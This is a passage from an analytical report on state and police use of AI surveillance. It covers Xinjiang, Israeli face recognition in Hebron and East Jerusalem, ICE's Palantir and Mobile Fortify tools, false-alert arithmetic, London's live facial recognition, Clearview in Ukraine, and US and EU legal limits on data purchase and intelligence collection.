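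### Xinjiang since 2020

The authorities gradually closed the most visible camps around 2019 and 2020. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, describes this as a change of tactics, from open internment to forced labour spread through the economy. It lists the IJOP among the systems that process data on the region, but its new evidence concerns other projects. Most of the public evidence on how the IJOP works dates from before 2020. Outsiders don't know how much it has changed since then, which rules it now uses or how many people it flags.

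Officials keep buying monitoring equipment, which shows that monitoring continues. Kondi searched about 420,000 government projects for mentions of data centres. One contract, from October 2024, provided a vocational school in Yanqi with a "smart campus" for 796,900 yuan (about $113,000). It called for 15 face-recognition terminals from the Chinese camera maker Hikvision, five to control access to the cafeteria and ten at building entrances. Each can store 50,000 faces. If a student breaks a curfew, the system sends staff an alert with a photograph.

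This contract is disturbing because a sanctioned paramilitary organisation runs the school, in a region where critics describe such schools as places of forced assimilation. A strict boarding school in another country might buy something similar to stop pupils from slipping out at night. The contract doesn't show how staff treat a student who misses curfew, and Kondi warns against drawing general conclusions from her case studies.

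Newer tools analyse what people write. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian research institute ASPI, describes how Chinese authorities use large language models to automate censorship and improve surveillance. According to Korea JoongAng Daily (2025), ASPI also found that the government was developing models to analyse public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. These models could matter a lot in Xinjiang, where the older platform relied mainly on facts such as a person's location and relatives.

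This may not work well yet. A law on "ethnic unity" that took effect in mid-2026 requires online platforms to delete and report content that undermines such unity. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) describe tests in which Chinese models still produced hate speech when asked in Kazakh or Mongolian. They conclude that the technology cannot yet meet the law's demands.

The tests may understate what police systems can do, because they covered publicly available models. Lopez and Ottinger think the state's progress in collecting minority-language data has not reached those models. The tests also measured whether models refuse to write hate speech, which is a different ability from recognising dissent.

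### Face recognition in Hebron and East Jerusalem

In the West Bank city of Hebron, some 33,000 Palestinians live in an area under Israeli military control alongside about 850 Israeli settlers. The Palestinians, unlike the settlers, have to pass through army checkpoints to reach work, schools and hospitals. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes a face-recognition system called Red Wolf that witnesses first encountered at one of these checkpoints in 2022. Cameras scan each person's face, and the system searches for a match in databases that contain only Palestinians. It also adds people to the databases without their consent.

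The databases grew partly through an app called Blue Wolf. Since 2020, commanders have told soldiers in Hebron to use it to photograph as many Palestinians as possible, and the app ranks units by how many pictures they take. When a soldier scans someone's face on the street, the phone brings up that person's file. One local activist told Amnesty, "Suddenly their behaviour towards us changes".

People in Xinjiang got into trouble because the system had flagged them, but in Hebron people can be stopped simply because the system has no record of them. Eyad, a resident quoted by Amnesty International, said that soldiers could tell people their name was not in the database and refuse to let them through to their own homes. An ordinary missed match, such as one caused by a poor photograph, might therefore leave someone unable to get through a turnstile.

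In East Jerusalem, the Israeli police rather than the army run a network of street cameras called Mabat 2000. Amnesty says the network can recognise faces and lets the authorities identify protesters and follow Palestinians through the Old City. Both systems are mass surveillance because they cover everyone who passes.

Amnesty's evidence consists of visits to both cities in May and June 2022, photographs and video, interviews with residents, and testimony from soldiers given through intermediaries such as Breaking the Silence, an Israeli veterans' group. This is good evidence that the systems exist and of how soldiers used Blue Wolf, because the soldiers and the people they photographed give similar accounts. It is weaker evidence of how the software works. No one has published an analysis of the code, as was done for the Xinjiang app, and outsiders can't check the error rate, how long the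 army keeps the data or which other agencies receive it.

The suppliers are uncertain too. Amnesty found cameras from Hikvision and from TKH Security, a Dutch company, in East Jerusalem, many of them models that can recognise faces. But it could not establish that they were connected to Mabat 2000, or who made the recognition software. (AnyVision, the Israeli firm that sponsored a face-recognition competition in 2020, reportedly operates in the territories, but that doesn't show that it built any of these systems.)

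Amnesty decided not to approach Israeli officials during its research because of the risk of leaks and the risks to its staff. It wrote to the government in April 2023 and had received no reply by publication. The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians* reports that the Israeli military then said it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations", which neither confirms nor denies the details.

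Israel faces armed attacks from the West Bank, and Amnesty International accepts that some Israeli policies may have had legitimate security aims. But Amnesty argues that the restrictions are grossly disproportionate and form part of a system of apartheid, an accusation that Israel rejects. Whether or not the accusation is true, the security argument has a difficulty, because a system that records only Palestinians can't detect a violent settler. The army has therefore built the system around one group rather than the risk of violence in general.

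### Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud

Phone interception reaches many more people than the cameras do. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' daily mobile calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The unit had reportedly turned to Microsoft because military servers could not hold so much audio.

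With such an archive, officers could go back to the calls of someone they had not suspected at the time, just as analysts in Baltimore could retrace people's movements. The journalists also described an older tool that scanned text messages in the West Bank and gave each message a risk rating based on its wording.

The evidence for these claims varies in strength. Leaked Microsoft documents indicated that the company's Dutch data centres held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to some 200 million hours of audio, but not that all of it was phone calls. Unnamed intelligence sources told the journalists that officers had consulted the recordings when preparing air strikes in Gaza and when looking for a reason to arrest somebody in the West Bank, neither of which outsiders can test.

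Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, it ordered a new review with an outside law firm. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The company disabled some services for one unit of the ministry, saying that it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

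Microsoft's admission is more credible because it was awkward for the company. However, Microsoft examined only its own business records, not its customer's files, so it could confirm that the ministry had rented the storage but not what was in it. The Israeli army had denied that Microsoft worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's findings.

The decision also may not have ended the surveillance, because a customer that needs only storage can rent it from another company. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere soon after the first story appeared. Microsoft continued to provide other services to Israel, including cybersecurity.

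### Whether security demand changed the products

These cases are strong evidence for the monitoring claim and also show control. They are much weaker evidence that security agencies shape commercial AI.

Police demand certainly produced the Xinjiang platform, but a state military contractor built it for that one customer, and there is no sign that it changed anything sold to civilians. Alongside it, the authorities used products that were already on sale. The app used the internet company Baidu's maps. The American firm Thermo Fisher supplied some of the police force's DNA sequencers, until it announced in 2019 that it would stop such sales to Xinjiang. The school contract in Yanqi specified Nvidia and AMD graphics cards that were designed for video games, not for watching students, and are too weak to fall under US export controls on AI chips.

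Azure is a similar case. Microsoft's engineers reportedly helped set up a separate area of the cloud that met Unit 8200's security requirements, which is a small instance of procurement pull. But the storage was the same product that banks and retailers rent. The test can't be applied to Red Wolf and Mabat 2000, because it isn't known who wrote the software or what it was before.

The economic studies of Chinese police contracts show effects on commercial products, but these came from face-recognition firms across the country that also had other customers. In Xinjiang and the Palestinian territories, most of the harm seems to come from how agencies used fairly ordinary technology, so controls on advanced chips or specialised surveillance software would miss much of it.

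### How far the evidence carries

Both places are extreme, which is why so many researchers have studied them. It would be a mistake to treat them as typical.

Xinjiang's methods have spread at least within China. The party secretary Chen Quanguo brought street-corner police stations to the region from Tibet, and some measures that began in Xinjiang were later adopted in Tibet. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi 2026) compared purchases in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and found that police bureaus were the main buyers in all four and were acquiring AI for biometric identification. The Inner Mongolia finding is notable because the Communist Party doesn't usually list Mongols among its worst enemies.

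Police forces that buy the same equipment do not necessarily run the same system. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed some 76,000 procurement notices from across China and found coordination "partial at best" and effectiveness uncertain. Xinjiang's platform may not have been connected to its counterparts in other provinces. Its app let officers looking into a person who had dropped out of sight record that the person had left Xinjiang, and Human Rights Watch points out that a connected platform would presumably have had that information already.

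The main obstacle to copying Xinjiang's system outside China is matching the manpower and coercive power behind the software. The authorities in Xinjiang had hundreds of thousands of officials to knock on doors, a dense network of checkpoints and the power to intern people without trial. Officials complained that answering the platform's alerts exhausted them. Language models could take over some of the reading and form-filling, which may reduce the number of officials needed, but camps would still need human staff.

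Legal and political limits differ even more. China's security ministry answers only to the Communist Party, and Palestinians in Hebron live under the army of a government they can't vote out. In Baltimore, residents could sue, a mayor could cancel the contract, and a court ruled against the police. Neither Xinjiang nor Hebron is a good test of the boomerang effect. Uyghurs are Chinese citizens, so the platform was domestic from the start, and the evidence on Red Wolf concerns only Palestinians under occupation.

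The evidence of capability does apply elsewhere. A government that can link most records through a single identity number and sets broad enough rules can single out thousands of people in a week with technology from 2017. Whether it then detains them depends on its police, courts and politics. The Microsoft case shows one check that doesn't depend on the government concerned. Palestinians had no court that could have closed the archive, but journalists and a foreign supplier forced the unit to move it. This worked only because the supplier cared about its reputation and an insider was willing to leak.

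## Security-built AI in policing and immigration enforcement

In democracies, courts and inspectors can usually learn something about the systems that civilian agencies use to watch people. Much of the recent evidence comes from the United States, where immigration officers have had to describe their software under oath. Most of these officers work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). One branch of ICE investigates crimes such as smuggling, and another finds and deports people who have no right to stay. Another DHS agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), guards the borders.

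### From intelligence analysts to deportation officers

Palantir made its first platform, Gotham, for analysts at defence and intelligence agencies, according to a company account reproduced by Renaissance Capital. Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025) reports that ICE has been a customer for more than a decade, so the relationship predates both Trump presidencies.

ICE's criminal investigators used two Palantir systems, FALCON to analyse data and Investigative Case Management to handle their files. Deportation officers had some access early on. DHS (2016) stated in its privacy assessment of the case-management system that these officers would query it for civil immigration cases too. The Intercept (2017) reported that Palantir's software gave immigration agents access to information from the CIA. When asked for its internal rules on FALCON, ICE said it had found none.

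In April 2025 ICE ordered a new platform called ImmigrationOS from Palantir for about $30 million. It was meant to help officers choose whom to arrest first, track people who leave the country on their own, and manage each case from start to finish. ICE avoided competitive bidding by adding the work to an existing Palantir contract, citing an "urgent and compelling" need. ICE argued that it could not properly carry out the president's executive orders without the new functions, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*.

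Intelligence demand still matters because ICE's attempt to build its own analysis platform went badly. In *‘Atrocious’ tech hurt ICE investigation branch efforts to counter fentanyl influx*, Wilkinson (2026) describes an inspector general's findings on the platform, RAVEn. DHS spent more than $150 million on it, put it into use in November 2022 and began shutting it down three years later. It often crashed and didn't produce leads, and agents had to do by hand what the previous system had automated. An outside vendor's replacement will cost another $39 million.

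RAVEn's failure suggests that a government agency can't easily reproduce the kind of software Palantir had spent years refining with intelligence analysts. But this is only one case, and government computer projects fail for many reasons. Other companies also sell data-fusion software.

The inspector general's figures also show that ICE investigators spent 31% fewer hours countering fentanyl in fiscal 2025 than in the year before, a drop of more than 250,000 hours, after their branch put immigration enforcement first.

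Palantir's position at ICE has kept growing. In October 2026 the agency cancelled a competition worth $5 million to $10 million for a system that tracks visa screening and moved the work to Palantir's Foundry. ICE named no price, schedule or reason for the choice, according to Tang (2026), in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*. An agency that already keeps many of its records with one company has an obvious reason to put the next system there as well. (Palantir developed Foundry later than Gotham, as it took on commercial customers, so not everything it sells to ICE began as an intelligence tool.)

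The needs of criminal investigators best explain why ICE first bought from Palantir, and immigration politics best explains its purchases since 2025. Intelligence agencies helped create Palantir, but there is no sign that they or the armed forces asked ICE to use it.

### What ELITE joins together

Deportation officers now carry a Palantir tool called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement) on their phones. *‘ELITE’*, the first report on the tool by the technology news site 404 Media, describes a map of potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. ICE used the map to find places where many people it might detain could be living.

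The dossier includes a photograph, a date of birth, the person's immigration number and the source of the address. The address's score out of 100 depends on where it came from and how recent it is. The user guide's examples include scores of 98.95 and 77.25, according to excerpts that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished. A score of 99 means only that the person probably lives at the address, though it is easy to misread as giving ICE a right to arrest them.

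Some of the addresses come from the federal health department, including data from Medicaid, the public health-insurance programme for people on low incomes (Fortune, 2026). Patients gave their addresses to get medical care, so this is a clear case of function creep. ICE has also shared voter data with Palantir, which was preparing to load it into a tool it had built for the agency, according to *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show* (Knutson, 2026). The agency plans to add records bought from a data broker.

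DHS describes the AI in ELITE much more modestly. Federal agencies have to publish an inventory of their uses of AI, and FedScoop reported that Palantir appeared in DHS's inventory for the first time in January 2026. In the entry for ELITE, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, DHS says that commercial language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants, where they are often buried in untidy text, and that officers then review the results. ELITE has been in use since June 2025.

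A rule requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and offer a way to appeal. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. DHS first presumed that ELITE was high-impact, then decided that it wasn't, reasoning that the models only tidy up addresses and officers make the decisions.

That is defensible for the language model alone, but officers use the whole product, including the map, and choosing which neighbourhood to raid has large effects on the people who live there. The most consequential part of ELITE, joining health records to immigration files, may involve hardly any AI. It is ordinary data fusion, which the rule on AI doesn't cover.

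ICE never published a legally required privacy assessment for ELITE, a Palantir app, according to *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026). The agency had just added more than 12,000 employees, and officers told Loftus that recruits could open the app before passing background checks. Recruits who would go on to fail those checks could therefore look up where thousands of people live.

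### The arrests in Oregon

ICE has a reasonable case for a tool of this kind. Congress has made it responsible for removing people who have no right to stay, and their addresses change. An officer with a current address is less likely to break into the wrong home, and one who can read a warrant's contents in seconds has more time to check them. A class action in Oregon over arrests without warrants made it clearer how officers used ELITE.

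One officer testified that the app was "kind of like Google Maps" and plotted people with an "immigration nexus". The term could cover anyone who had earlier contact with the immigration authorities, including people who had since become citizens. Testimony also described the leads as generally "not accurate", according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*.

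In the town of Woodburn, officers went to an apartment complex that one of them called "target rich". They read out number plates to a colleague, who looked up the owners in a database. When a man got into a van whose registered owner was on a target list, they followed it without confirming who was driving. An agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

In February 2026, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered immigration agents in Oregon to stop making arrests without a warrant unless the person was likely to escape (Rush, 2026, *ICE agents can’t make warrantless arrests in Oregon*). He found that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they expected to find farm workers, and that their claimed suspicion of smuggling was a pretext. The government's lawyers had argued that a January memo already required agents to document the likelihood of escape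 every time. The government appealed in April (Yoder, 2026, *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*).

The order restricts arrests but not the software, which seems right. Officers who knew where farm workers lived could have staked out the same building without an app. ELITE helped officers pick a place faster and made the choice look precise, but the arrest target gave them a reason not to wait for a better match.

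Immigration politics explains ELITE better than anything else. It went into use within five months of the inauguration of a president who had promised mass deportation, and a White House adviser publicly set a goal of 3,000 arrests a day. ELITE maps where people with any immigration history live, which is useful mainly to an agency that needs to make large numbers of arrests. Ordinary police work would have called for a tool that finds particular fugitives.

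### A border system on the street

During the same arrests, an officer photographed the lead plaintiff and ran her picture through a second app, Mobile Fortify. The app returned a similar-looking person, but the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not", and another search returned someone else. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes what appears to be the same incident and reports that both names were wrong.

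According to DHS's *Mobile Fortify*, the app uses an officer's phone to capture a face, fingerprints or an identity document and sends the data to CBP. CBP's systems compare the data with existing records and return possible matches, which the app displays with biographical details. ICE does not own the matching models and did not test them. CBP's supplier is NEC, a Japanese electronics company.

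CBP normally uses a facial recognition system to check travellers as they enter or leave the country, 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* reported, but ICE has used it through an app on streets and in car parks. The databases behind the app contain more than 1.2 billion face images, and agents have used the app on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). EPIC (2025) found in an internal privacy document that people cannot refuse a scan and that the government keeps the data for 15 years, even for citizens.

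DHS argues that the app identifies people faster when officers have little information and would otherwise have to search several systems. A quick and correct match could also spare a citizen a long detention. This argument depends on what officers do with a doubtful result. ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status. CBP, which developed the app and has more experience with the technology, is more cautious. According to a letter that EPIC (2025) organised, CBP doesn't treat a face match as conclusive and checks identity documents when there is a problem.

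DHS rates Mobile Fortify as high-impact, but in its January 2026 inventory, about eight months after officers began using the app, it still described the testing, impact assessment, training and appeal process as "in-progress". The White House budget office had told agencies to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet the requirements by 3 April. In July, DHS published an updated inventory with most of the missing sections for high-impact systems filled in, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

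The update moved ICE's number-plate reader back to a "pilot", which has lighter requirements, and deleted the reader's safeguard entries. It also retired the "Hurricane Score", which had rated people's likelihood of absconding from one to five since 2019, so ICE does sometimes give up such tools.

Congress's auditors had found in February that the inventory contained the required information, but its entries give little detail about how well the enforcement tools perform, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) notes. Oversight of suppliers is also patchy elsewhere in the department. In September an inspector general's audit found that a face-recognition vendor at airport checkpoints could extract images of travellers' passports and driving licences without the TSA's knowledge, according to Kimery's *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked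 oversight of vendor access* (2026).

The app is spreading to ordinary policing. CBP released a version for state and local forces in November 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) reported that by June 2026 ICE wanted to give its face recognition to thousands of local officers.

Immigration politics is again the best explanation for the adoption of the Mobile Fortify app, and military demand had little to do with it. DHS explicitly linked the app's rollout to an executive order on immigration that Trump signed on his first day in office, according to a WIRED investigation quoted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*. The Pentagon's FERET programme listed border crossings among its intended uses in the 1990s, but CBP built its own system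 for travellers and bought the matching software from a commercial supplier.

### Why an accurate system can produce mostly false alerts

Police also use live facial recognition on crowds. Cameras compare every passer-by with a watchlist of wanted people and alert officers to a match. The reliability of an alert depends on how rare wanted people are in the crowd, as well as on the software.

Suppose that cameras scan a million faces, of which 100 belong to wanted people. The software detects 90% of those and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else. It then gives 90 true alerts. It also gives about 1,000 false ones, because 0.1% of the other 999,900 people is 999.9. Of roughly 1,090 alerts, only 90 are right, or about one in twelve. As a formula:

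share of alerts that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of passers-by who are wanted (0.0001), d is the share of wanted people whom the software detects (0.9), and f is the false-match rate (0.001). The result is 0.083, so about eleven of every twelve matches would be wrong, even though the software is 99.9% accurate on innocent people.

Having an officer compare the two pictures helps. If the officer rejects 90% of the false alerts and mistakenly rejects 10% of the true ones, 81 true and 100 false alerts remain, so about 45% are correct. The comparison is hard because the software has already picked out the strangers who look most like the suspect. An officer with a daily arrest target may also be reluctant to reject a match.

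A smaller watchlist also reduces false alerts. In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory tested the software used by London's Metropolitan Police. At one setting, a watchlist of 10,000 people produced a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000, while a list of 1,000 produced one for about one in 60,000.

The effect of shortening the list depends on who is removed. If the police in the example cut it to a tenth of its length at random, false alerts fall to about 100, but only ten of the wanted passers-by remain on the list, and the software finds nine of them. Far fewer innocent people are stopped, but one alert in twelve is right, the same share as before. If the police make the same cut by removing only people who are unlikely to be in the area, they may keep all 90 true alerts, in which case nearly half of the alerts will be right.

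Mobile Fortify is used differently, usually on people officers have already stopped, but its database is far larger than any watchlist. If a search covered all 1.2 billion images, it would return about one wrong candidate on average, even with a false-match rate of one in a billion per comparison.

### Live facial recognition in London

London's figures are much better than those in the example. According to the Metropolitan Police's annual report on live facial recognition, the force used it 203 times in the year to September 2025 and scanned 3,147,436 faces. The cameras produced 2,077 alerts, ten of which were false, and the operations led to 962 arrests.

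More than 99% of the alerts were right, compared with 8% in the example. The main reason is that the police set a strict threshold for a match, which kept the false-alert rate to about one in 315,000 faces instead of one in 1,000. The share of faces belonging to people on the watchlist was also higher than in the example, at about one in 1,500. At the example's false-alert rate, the same cameras would have produced more than 3,000 false alerts.

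The police compile these numbers themselves, and nobody can count the wanted people whom the cameras missed. Some of the people arrested may not be convicted, and officers might have found some of them anyway. Even so, ten errors in three million scans is a strong result, and some of the arrests clearly mattered. In one case the cameras identified a registered sex offender who was with a six-year-old girl in breach of a court order.

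Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black. Ten cases are too few to measure a bias, but the pattern is worrying. A false match can also have serious consequences for the person flagged. In February 2024 officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a black volunteer who works against knife crime, because of one. They asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them identification.

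British courts have also constrained facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Those two decisions have the most influence on how many innocent people get stopped.

Face-recognition cameras are mass surveillance, even though police use them to look for particular people. Police demand explains their adoption. NEC supplies both the Metropolitan Police and CBP, which suggests that the rules around face recognition matter at least as much as the supplier. London's police search for a limited list of people, set a strict match threshold and publish their errors. ICE can scan anyone its officers stop, searches a far larger collection, and has called the result definitive.

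### Clearview AI and the war in Ukraine

Clearview AI, a New York start-up founded in 2017, built a facial-recognition database of the general public by copying billions of photographs from social media and other websites without asking the people in them. A police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person and gets back similar faces, with links to the pages where they appeared. Kashmir Hill revealed the company's work in 2020 in the New York Times article *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It*. By then, more than 600 law-enforcement agencies had tried the service.

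Clearview's facial recognition service can be very useful to detectives who have a photograph of someone but no name, such as a child in an abuse video. ICE signed a new contract with Clearview in September 2025 for the stated purposes of investigating child exploitation and assaults on officers. The second purpose is more open to abuse at a time of protests against ICE, because the agency can also use the service to identify people who were only standing near an assault.

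The size of the database also makes false matches more likely. In 2022 police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid for thefts in Louisiana after a detective there relied on a Clearview match. Reid, who said he had never visited Louisiana, spent six days in jail.

Clearview grew without guidance from any military programme. Its early money came from private investors, including Peter Thiel, and it offered its service to shops and banks as well as to the police. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit by agreeing to stop selling its face database to most private companies in the United States, which left government agencies as its main market. Police demand and the large number of photographs people had put online best explain its success.

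Military use of Clearview came later. In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, the company offered Ukraine its service for free, and the defence ministry began using it. Clearview had more than two billion images from the Russian social network VKontakte, which made it unusually good at finding Russians. Officials used it to check people at checkpoints, identify dead soldiers, and look for suspected infiltrators. Drew Harwell reported in the Washington Post in April 2022 that officials had run more than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russians, and that volunteers had told hundreds of families that a relative had died, sometimes including photographs of the body.

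By late 2023, more than 1,500 Ukrainian officials in 18 agencies were using Clearview and had identified more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials, according to Vera Bergengruen's *Ukraine's 'Secret Weapon' Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company*, in Time. These numbers came from people with an interest in the tool's success, and there is no published count of mistakes. Injuries can make a dead person's face hard to match. A wrong match could lead a mother to believe that her living son is dead, or get a civilian detained as a spy at a checkpoint.

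Ukraine had an obvious military need, and Clearview could meet it within weeks because American police forces had been using the product for years. This is an example of spin-on, since the technology moved from policing to military use, the opposite direction from the boomerang effect.

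## Purchased data, legal exemptions and what AI adds

American police generally need a warrant to get a phone's location history. Government agencies that buy similar records from companies maintain that they don't need one. Intelligence agencies can also collect foreigners' messages without a separate warrant for each person, and they collect many Americans' messages in the process. Officials and lawmakers wrote most of these rules when agencies collected far more than their staff could read, so the lack of staff protected people in ways the law did not.

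### Buying data that would otherwise require a warrant

In *Carpenter*, the 2018 case that the Baltimore judges relied on, the Supreme Court required a warrant for seven days of phone-location records. The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union had no suspect, so they asked Google for the location records of phones that had been nearby. The Court held, six to three, that obtaining such records is a search under the Fourth Amendment, even if they cover only a short time.

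Commercially available information is personal data that anyone, including a government agency, can buy from a company. For example, a weather app might send a phone's location to an advertising firm, which sells it to a data broker, which resells it. According to Just Security, agencies argue that *Carpenter* applies only when the government compels a company to produce records, not when the company sells them.

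*Chatrie* can be read as not covering purchased data. In the passage quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand" the information, and a buyer doesn't demand anything. But the Court reasoned that people can expect records of their phone's location to stay private, and a sale exposes those records just as much. Until the Court rules on purchases, *Chatrie* may even lead agencies to buy more records, because it made demanding them harder.

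The Pentagon acknowledges buying commercial data but has not revealed how much. Journalists reported in 2020 that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several military branches have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and includes some people's browsing history.

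Agencies may buy much more data than their officials look at. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search the American part of its phone-location data. That number is reassuring if it is accurate and typical, but only the agency's own rules kept it low.

In a report written in 2022 and declassified in 2023, a panel advising the director of national intelligence found that purchased data was valuable for intelligence work. The panel also found that this data now covered nearly everyone and was of a kind that agencies could once have obtained only by investigating a particular person, if at all. It warned that the data could be misused for blackmail or stalking. One of its main recommendations was that agencies catalogue what they were buying, which suggests that nobody had a full list.

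The panel also observed that no government could have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, but that smartphones and online advertising had achieved much the same result without government involvement. Advertisers paid for the tracking, and agencies later bought the data. This supports the claim that agencies monitor civilians but counts against the claim that they shaped the technology, at least in this market.

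There is a reasonable case for letting agencies buy data that anyone else can buy. Otherwise, a foreign intelligence service could buy location records from American soldiers' phones while the Pentagon could not. Companies also sell the data voluntarily. However, the people in the records usually don't know about the sale, and a government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest them or put them on a watchlist.

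The intelligence agencies adopted a common policy on purchased data in 2024. It calls for extra protection of "sensitive" data but does not say that location records count as sensitive. The agency that wants to use a dataset decides whether it contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information and which safeguards to apply.

### Foreign targets and American messages

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government target people outside the United States who are not US persons, a term that mainly means citizens and permanent residents. Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask a special court to approve the kinds of intelligence they want and their procedures for handling it. An analyst, rather than the court, chooses each target, explains in writing what intelligence the person is likely to provide, and enters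 an identifier such as an email address. American phone and internet companies must then hand over that person's communications.

The number of Section 702 targets rose 30%, from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026). Section 702 does not allow bulk collection, so every target needs an individual decision.

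If a foreign engineer on the list writes to a cousin in Ohio, the government gets the cousin's messages too. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee and a supporter of the law, stresses in *One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* (Himes, 2026) that it captures Americans' information only when a target is "talking to, or about, that U.S. person". With this many targets, that could still include many Americans. If each target had been in touch with three different Americans, the database would contain messages from about a million of them. The true number could be much higher or lower, and the National Security Agency (NSA) has refused to estimate it.

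The main dispute is over the FBI's power to search part of the collected material for a particular American without a warrant. Just Security recounts that the surveillance court found "persistent and widespread" violations of the rules, including searches for people arrested at protests and checks on political donors. These searches were function creep, because the government had collected the messages for foreign intelligence.

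Congress tightened the rules in April 2024. FBI staff now have to give a written reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for a US person, and the Justice Department audits every such search. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, gives the following totals:

| Year | FBI searches for US persons |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
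| 2025 | 7,413 |

More than half of the fall came before the new law, so the FBI's earlier internal changes probably explain part of it. The figures may also be too low. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, testified to the Senate that the FBI had failed to track all of its searches.

Opponents of a warrant requirement argue that the government may read what it already lawfully holds. *Section 702*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, compares searching this data to the FBI getting a suspect's tax return from the IRS, which requires no warrant. It also notes that the surveillance court has held four times that such a search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. A federal district judge in New York has since ruled that these searches generally do require a warrant (*United States v. Hasbajrami*, made public in January 2025).

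The tax comparison is weaker than it looks, because a taxpayer knowingly sends the form to the government, while the cousin in Ohio wrote to a relative. The government could collect the cousin's messages without a warrant only because it was interested in somebody else, so it seems reasonable to require one once it becomes interested in the cousin.

Supporters also point to the law's usefulness. By the government's count, Section 702 material feeds into more than 60% of the president's daily briefing (Michigan Public, 2026). That is a strong argument for collecting foreigners' messages but a weak one against a warrant requirement, because the requirement would apply only to searches for Americans.

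### Executive Order 12333

A second authority, Executive Order 12333, is broader and much less visible. President Reagan signed it in 1981, and it governs intelligence collection abroad that falls outside the surveillance act. Agencies can use it to collect data in bulk, without naming a target. Under its SOMALGET programme, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Israel's Unit 8200 kept a similar archive of Palestinian calls on Microsoft's servers.

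No court supervises this collection, and the agencies don't have to publish annual figures on it. They write their own rules for handling Americans' information, which the attorney general must approve. According to Just Security, they almost certainly gather far more this way than under Section 702. That is plausible, since recording a whole country's calls produces more data than monitoring selected accounts, but outsiders can't check it.

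Foreigners have the least protection under both authorities. A 2022 executive order added some safeguards for people of any nationality and a way for residents of certain countries to seek redress. In 2025 the US privacy oversight board found that agencies had updated their policies to match. But requiring a warrant to search Americans' messages would not protect a student in Nairobi whose email account an agency had targeted.

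### One camera system under two sets of rules in Europe

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI according to how much harm it could do. It does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whatever kind of organisation is doing the work.

The EU's AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places except to find missing people or victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Police who use live face recognition cameras in a railway station to find a shoplifter, for example, break the law.

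The police could use the system to look for a murderer, but only if national law allows it and a judge or independent authority approves. They would also have to assess the effect on people's rights and register the system in an EU database. In an emergency, they could start using it without approval but would have to request approval within 24 hours.

The country's security service could use the same cameras and software to look for a foreign spy, and none of those rules would apply. Passengers would notice no difference, because the system scans every face in both cases.

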